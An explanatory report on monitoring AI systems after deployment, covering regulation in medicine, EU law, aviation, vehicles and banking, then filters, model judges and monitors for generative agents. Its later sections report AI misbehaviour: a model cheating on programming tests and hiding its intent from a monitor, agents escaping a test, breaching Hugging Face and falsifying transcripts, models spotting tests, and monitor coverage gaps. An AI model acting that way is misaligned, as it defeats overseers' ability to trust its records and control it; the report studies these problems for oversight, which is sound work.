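Regulators can require a company to measure how well a model works in use, to report harm, and to withdraw a dangerous system. As of December 2026, most binding rules concern reporting harm. Few require measuring accuracy, and many AI-specific rules have not taken effect.

| Sector | Who must monitor | What they must measure | What they must report | Who can order a stop | Binding now? |
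|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Makers | Complaints and failures, but not accuracy in general | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA | Yes |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Suppliers and users | Performance throughout the system's life | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
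| Aircraft in the EU | Makers and operators | Safety problems in service | Safety occurrences | Aviation authorities | General rules yes, AI rules no |
| Cars with automated lane keeping | Makers | Incidents while the system is driving | Critical incidents | Vehicle approval authorities | Yes, where a country applies the UN regulation |
| US banks | Banks | Forecasts against outcomes | Test results, to supervisors | Bank supervisors | Capital rules yes, general model guidance no |

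### Reports of harm from medical devices

In the United States, a device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

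The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, although companies start most recalls themselves. It can also order the makers of some higher-risk devices to study how those devices perform after release. Without such an order or a condition of approval, a maker has no general duty to keep measuring its model's accuracy. These rules don't cover some software that supports doctors' decisions. Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, though the FDA had never reviewed it.

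This system works best for devices that fail visibly, such as a pump that stops. If a model misses a cancer and the radiologist accepts its result, the record shows the missed cancer but not the model's part in it. A slow loss of accuracy is even harder to report, because nothing distinguishes the additional missed cases from those the model would have missed anyway.

### How well do the reports capture AI errors?

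In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports to the FDA from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved a problem with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A maker that checks only its algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

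Many reports contain too little information to show whether a model was at fault. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and could not tell for another 148 (34%). The share that did involve the AI could be from almost none to 60%.

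In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The other devices may be very safe, or their errors may go unnoticed. The researchers also criticised the FDA's database for having no proper way to record distribution shift.

Manufacturers often miss the binding 30-day deadline. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on medical devices of all kinds. They found that 71% reached the FDA within 30 days and 9% arrived after more than 180 days. Many of the remaining reports lacked usable dates.

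Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This supports close monitoring in the first year, although a recall may concern a cable or a screen rather than the model.

None of these studies can show what share of AI errors are reported to the FDA, because nobody has counted the errors that go unreported. To find out, researchers would have to review a random sample of patients' records, identify the model's mistakes and look for matching reports.

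### The FDA's search for a way to measure performance

The FDA has recognised that reports of harm are not enough. Its *Request For Public Comment* (30 September 2025) says that makers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The agency asked what hospitals and companies measure, where they get their data, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance falls.

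The FDA was most interested in methods that already work at scale in clinics. There may be few to choose from, since live evaluations of monitoring methods are rare. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request did not propose any new policy, and the agency's later steps have not created a general duty to monitor accuracy:

- In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes questions about monitoring after release. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.
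- In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive said the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but that he gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI has also opened its own device problem reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports.

In an earlier draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA says that makers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Even final FDA guidance is only advice, but the agency can make monitoring binding for a particular device by including it in the conditions of authorisation, as it does with the predetermined change control plans described earlier.

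The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*. They reviewed 22 studies and the US rules for hospital AI, and identified monitoring after release as one of four critical gaps. While that gap remains, it would be risky to accept weaker checks before release in return for stronger ones afterwards.

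### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed monitoring rules. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The chest X-ray study described earlier suggests that awareness alone does not prevent automation bias. The supplier must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but that figure may not hold in a particular hospital, as happened with the Epic model.

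An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

The supplier must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, it must also report serious incidents to the authorities. It generally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities can order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

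### Which dates apply now?

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, accuracy, logs and users' monitoring, for standalone systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI that is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
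| Suppliers' monitoring and incident reports | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment did not postpone the articles on suppliers' monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that these articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in several kinds of regulated product. The text also gives reasons to doubt this. The rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates, and a system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The monitoring plan is also part of a technical file that suppliers do not yet have to prepare.

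The official guidance does not settle the starting date. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026, but it came out before the postponement. A cautious supplier should therefore start monitoring now. It may get little help from regulators, since the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027 and its template will be voluntary. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement also depends on each country having an authority in place.

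The exemption for older systems gives suppliers a reason not to update their models. A supplier can keep selling new copies of a 2026 model without meeting the high-risk rules if it leaves the model unchanged, but it may have to meet all of them if it redesigns the model to correct a decline in accuracy. Models that nobody updates are also the most exposed to distribution shift.

In the meantime, the EU's medical device law gives European patients some protection. It already requires makers to collect data on their products after release and report serious incidents, whether or not a product contains AI.

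### Aviation

Aircraft makers, airlines and maintenance companies in the EU must report dangerous events. An organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the authority, and must then analyse the event and follow up. Authorities can ground an aircraft type. These rules cover a fault in a learned component like any other fault, but they were not written to detect a gradual loss of accuracy that has not yet caused an incident.

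The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing more specific rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It expects these to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the first document as a proposal and did not list a second.

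The conference paper suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changed data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour during operation. It also recommends asking for more evidence where people rely more heavily on the AI. If someone independently checks every output of a tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. Given how often reviewers accept wrong advice, an authority should ask for proof that this check works.

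In June 2026, EASA also released a draft concept paper that covers systems working with no person present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 or ED-324. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, so the duty to monitor them in service would still come mainly from airworthiness rules. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed it as a draft due by 31 December 2026. Publication alone would not make it binding, because an aviation authority also has to accept it as a way to meet the authority's rules.

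The AI Act's monitoring duties do not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. EU law now requires aviation rule-makers to take account of the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but not of its articles on monitoring and incident reports. Aviation will therefore have to rely on its existing reporting rules for both.

### Road vehicles

Car makers have several voluntary standards to choose from, but the binding rules are narrower.

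| Document | What it calls for in operation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Watch for hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera that misreads an unusual scene, then assess and reduce the risk | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Monitor AI components in use, check that their safety argument still holds, and control changes to them | Voluntary, and an early form of standard |
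| UL 4600 | Track measurements that could disprove claims in the safety case | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 157 | Record when the automated lane-keeping system is driving, monitor incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority | Binding in countries that apply it |
| New UN regulation on automated driving | Run a safety management system, monitor vehicles in service and report the results | Agreed in draft in January 2026, for a vote that June |

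The new UN regulation could not bind anyone before about the start of 2027, even if countries adopted it in June, because a new regulation takes effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice of it.

A crash in San Francisco shows why it is useful for a regulator to be able to stop a system. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road safety regulator and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The case suggests that regulators also need direct access to a vehicle's records, since a company under pressure may not report everything.

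### Why did continuing checks become routine in banks?

US banks have checked their models systematically for longer than most industries. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. The agencies expected banks to have people independent of the developers validate each model, to monitor models in use, and to compare forecasts with outcomes. They also recommended keeping a list of all models and reviewing each at least once a year. Supervisors could criticise a bank that neglected the guidance, even though it was not law, and large banks built departments to follow it.

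The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still emphasizes validation and monitoring, but states that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

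These checks became routine partly because of supervision, but also because banks learn some outcomes quickly and lose money directly when their forecasts are wrong. A trading model, for example, predicts how much the bank might lose tomorrow, and the bank knows the actual result a day later.

Binding capital rules for banks include a simple test that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced in 1996. Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. If the bank exceeds the estimate no more than four times in that period, it must hold capital of roughly three times the equivalent estimate for ten days. The multiplier rises at the fifth excess loss and reaches four at the tenth.

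Even this test is fairly weak. A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed its limit on 2% of days, has a 44% chance of four or fewer exceptions, which bring no penalty. Most hospitals would welcome 250 prompt outcomes a year for a model, but chance still has a large effect on the result of a test with that many.

### How good are the banks' checks?

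Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large US banks' forecasts of trading losses. The forecasts were no better than a simple statistical model of each bank's past profits and losses. They were often too cautious, but the losses that exceeded them could be very large and tended to come close together.

Formal validation can also fail. In January 2012, one office at JPMorgan Chase introduced a new risk model that halved the office's reported risk, from $132 million to $66 million. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made risk look smaller. The office later lost about $6.2 billion. The 2011 guidance already covered the bank, which had a model inventory, a review group and an approval process, but the review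 group approved the model before anyone had fixed its known weaknesses.

Credit models are harder to check than trading models. A loan may take years to go bad, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender that wrongly rejects good applicants loses some profit, but the applicants bear most of the harm. Similarly, the patient suffers most from a missed case of sepsis. Banking's success with trading models is therefore weaker evidence that hospitals would monitor their models without a legal duty.

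### Should monitoring be a legal duty?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that a single organisation may see too few cases to recognise a fault. Suppose a scanner's software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 scans. A hospital that makes 5,000 scans a year will see one such error every two years on average, and will probably treat it as bad luck. But 200 such hospitals would see 100 errors a year, and a regulator or supplier that received reports of even a quarter of them could spot the pattern.

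Compulsory measurement is harder to justify for small users. At 7% prevalence, the smallest Tennessee hospital described earlier would have about 16 true cases each quarter. Even if a model's true sensitivity stayed at 80%, the measured figure would vary by chance, falling between 62% and 94% in about 19 quarters out of 20. The hospital would spend staff time on a figure too imprecise to reassure the regulator or help a patient.

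Binding rules can also produce little compliance. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish audits of some automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. Any rule that lets companies classify their own systems makes violations hard to detect in this way.

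Small organisations should not be completely exempt, because a small lender's faulty model can harm an applicant as much as a large bank's can, and independent hospitals already monitor less than those in larger systems. It seems better to give the most demanding work to suppliers, who can combine results from many sites. A small hospital would then have to send its outcomes to the supplier, report serious errors and name someone who can switch the model off. How often anyone has to measure accuracy should depend on how much harm a fault could do and how quickly outcomes arrive.

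Regulators would also have to check more than whether the documents exist. They could draw a random sample of cases from a few hospitals, compare the model's outputs with what happened to the patients, and see how many serious errors the supplier had found and reported.

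## Which of these checks work for generative models and agents?

Most of the checks described so far were designed for models that output a number or a category, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. A **generative model** outputs text, images or code. An **agent** is a generative model connected to tools. Software carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

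Open-ended text often has no single correct answer. Two doctors can summarise the same record well in different words, so software cannot score a summary by comparing it with a stored one. Somebody first has to define what counts as a failure. The conditions of use are also hard to state. SMIRK's developers could specify a rural road in clear daylight, but people can ask a chatbot about anything and paste in any document.

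The supplier may also change the model without telling its customers. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can ask for a fixed version, and can test the model every day with the same few hundred questions. Generative models usually choose their words partly at random, so the hospital has to ask each question several times to tell a real change from chance.

An agent can also reach an acceptable result through an unsafe step. For example, it might book the right appointment after opening the records of patients it had no reason to look up. Naveed and colleagues note in their 2026 review that checking only the final answer can also miss loops, unnecessary use of tools and half-finished tasks. The risk of an unsafe step grows with the length of the task. If each step has a 99% chance of being safe and the steps are independent, the chance that all steps in a 100-step task are safe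 is 37%.

### Input and output filters

A filter is a runtime monitor for text. An input filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and an output filter stops dangerous answers before they reach the user. Most modern filters are themselves models trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text.

Anthropic's filters to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons from its Claude models are among the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on 10,000 requests that used tricks to get around a model's safety training. The filters cut the share of requests that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a version that needs less computation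 because it runs a quick check on everything and a slower one only on suspicious conversations. It refused 0.05% of live traffic.

The 4.4% applies to a fixed list of attacks, and a determined attacker will keep looking for new ones. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system, four of the 339 participants got past every level. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because an attacker's attempts are not independent trials with a constant failure rate.

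A filter also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The share of dangerous requests a filter stops is

share stopped = share of traffic covered × share caught when the filter runs

A filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests but covers only 80% of traffic stops 76% of them. Improving the filter to catch 99% raises this to 79%, while extending the original filter to all traffic raises it to 95%. A company could find gaps in coverage quickly by sending a known forbidden request through every route each day.

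### A second model as judge

A **model judge** is a second model that grades outputs against written instructions, such as "mark any statement that the patient's record does not support". Philip Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a judge called VeriFact on statements from hospital discharge summaries. It agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Another judge, tested by Emma Croxford and colleagues (2025), took only 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records. Both teams used stored records, so neither result shows how well a judge works in daily use.

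Even a fairly accurate judge can badly misstate how often a system fails. Suppose 2% of a system's summaries contain a serious error, and the judge flags 85% of those but also 5% of the good ones. Then

measured failure rate = 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.6%

This is more than three times the true rate. If the developers halve the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.8%. If the true rate instead stays at 2% and the supplier's update lowers the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 3%, the measured rate falls to 4.6%, although the summaries are no better.

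A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − F) / (S − F)

Here S is the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and F is the share of good ones that it flags. In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.066 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 2%, but this result is very sensitive to F. If the team estimates F from 500 good summaries, its true value could plausibly be from 3% to 7%, which would put the corrected failure rate between zero and about 4%. If people graded 500 random summaries directly and found ten errors, the range would be narrower, at about 1% to 3.6%.

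The judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. Out of 10,000 summaries it would flag 660, 170 of them bad, while a random sample of 660 would contain only about 13 bad ones. A team should therefore read the flagged summaries to learn what goes wrong and a random sample to estimate how often it happens. It should also choose a judge that differs from the model being graded, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

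### Human grading of a random sample

Human grading is slower, but it can measure the whole deployed system. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) used it at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked clinicians' decisions and warned them about possible errors. Independent physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The physicians graded the care that patients received, so the result accounts for warnings that clinicians ignored.

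At ten minutes per visit, grading the sample would have taken physicians about 940 hours. Few clinics could spare that much time every month, although a sample of 200 would take only about 33 hours. Graders also make mistakes, as the disagreements between clinicians in the VeriFact study show, and their false alarms inflate the measured failure rate just as a judge's do. Having two people grade each case and a third settle disagreements reduces this bias but at least doubles the grading time.

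### Records of each step

To find unsafe steps, engineers need a record of every action an agent takes, what each tool returned and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model being trained learned to cheat without mentioning it. Training a model against a monitor can therefore make the monitor less useful.

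False alarms add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of safe 100-step tasks at least once. To keep that share at 5%, the monitor can wrongly flag only about 0.05% of safe steps.

An agent may also tamper with its own records. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating transcripts as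 untrusted and protecting the recording software as a critical part of security, which in practice means storing the records where the agent cannot change them.

### What frontier developers monitor

The companies that build the most capable models also use them as agents for their own work. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main form of oversight for these agents. They want independent evaluators to test several claims, including that the monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and can be trusted.

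Coverage has been a weak point of monitoring. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, quoted by Henry, OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier, but it was not running at the time. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

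There is less public evidence on how much the monitors catch. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but IT Brief Australia reports that the company considers this test easier than real use in several respects. Even when a monitor detects a problem, the response can be slow. In another OpenAI case, to which Rein links, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run still continued for another two and a half hours, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 900 more actions.

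Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It divides its argument into numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists the argument's limitations. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

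After seeing examples missing from the public version, the reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public report could be too confident in it. The review was fairly light, as it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although METR states that it changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

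Some newer monitors examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic wants them because its recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate internal activity into words already support monitors in production at Anthropic, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

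### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Developers increasingly split large tasks among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent built on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for at least 95% sensitivity and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

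A single agent tended to favour sensitivity, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software, more often favoured the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so more capable models do not always have larger gaps.

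The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete software on real data less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the gap.

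| Arrangement | Sensitivity compared with the ordinary team, average over five models |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points higher, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification for the whole system | 15 points higher |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points higher |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points higher |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points higher |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Naming a safety lead worked better with some models than others, and adding the specification made the result more reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

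All five models in the study came from one company. Higher sensitivity also meant spending more money, so the results partly show which of two conflicting instructions each team followed. A model judged from the transcripts who had tested or fixed what, and its input included how each run had ended, which may have influenced its verdicts. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly on the news task. Even so, naming one responsible agent takes little effort, and hospitals that make several groups accountable for the same models face a similar problem.

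### Which earlier methods carry over?

Methods that limit harm or assign responsibility carry over best, because they do not require anyone to define a correct answer.

| Method | Use with generative models and agents |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Carries over. An agent can start by reading files, then draft changes, then act with approval, and only later act alone |
| Logging | Carries over, if the log includes every step and the agent cannot edit it |
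| Fallback | Carries over, if stopping halfway is safe |
| Clear authority | Carries over. Someone must be able to stop an agent within minutes |
| Calibration and conformal prediction | Work for tasks with a fixed list of answers, but open-ended text first needs a definition of "correct" |
| Tests for changed inputs | Can detect new topics or wording, but a change in topic may have little to do with failures |
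| Silent trial | Works for text, but only partly for agents |

Fallbacks need some adaptation for agents. The Simplex architecture checks whether a system could still recover after a command, and the equivalent check for an agent is whether someone could undo its action. Software can let an agent move a file to a recycle bin or draft an email, but require approval before it permanently deletes the file or sends the email. This works only if the engineers have correctly identified which actions can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

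A silent trial is harder to adapt to agents because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last one. If the agent proposes to cancel an appointment and the software does not cancel it, the agent will choose its next step with the appointment still in place, which would not happen in real use. Engineers can instead let the agent act on a copy of the system, but the copy will not include replies from real people.

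Testing on a copy also assumes that the agent behaves there as it would in real use. A sepsis model cannot tell a trial from a working ward, but a capable agent may notice signs of a test and behave differently. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, passing even a large number of tests may reveal little about how the agent will act in real use.
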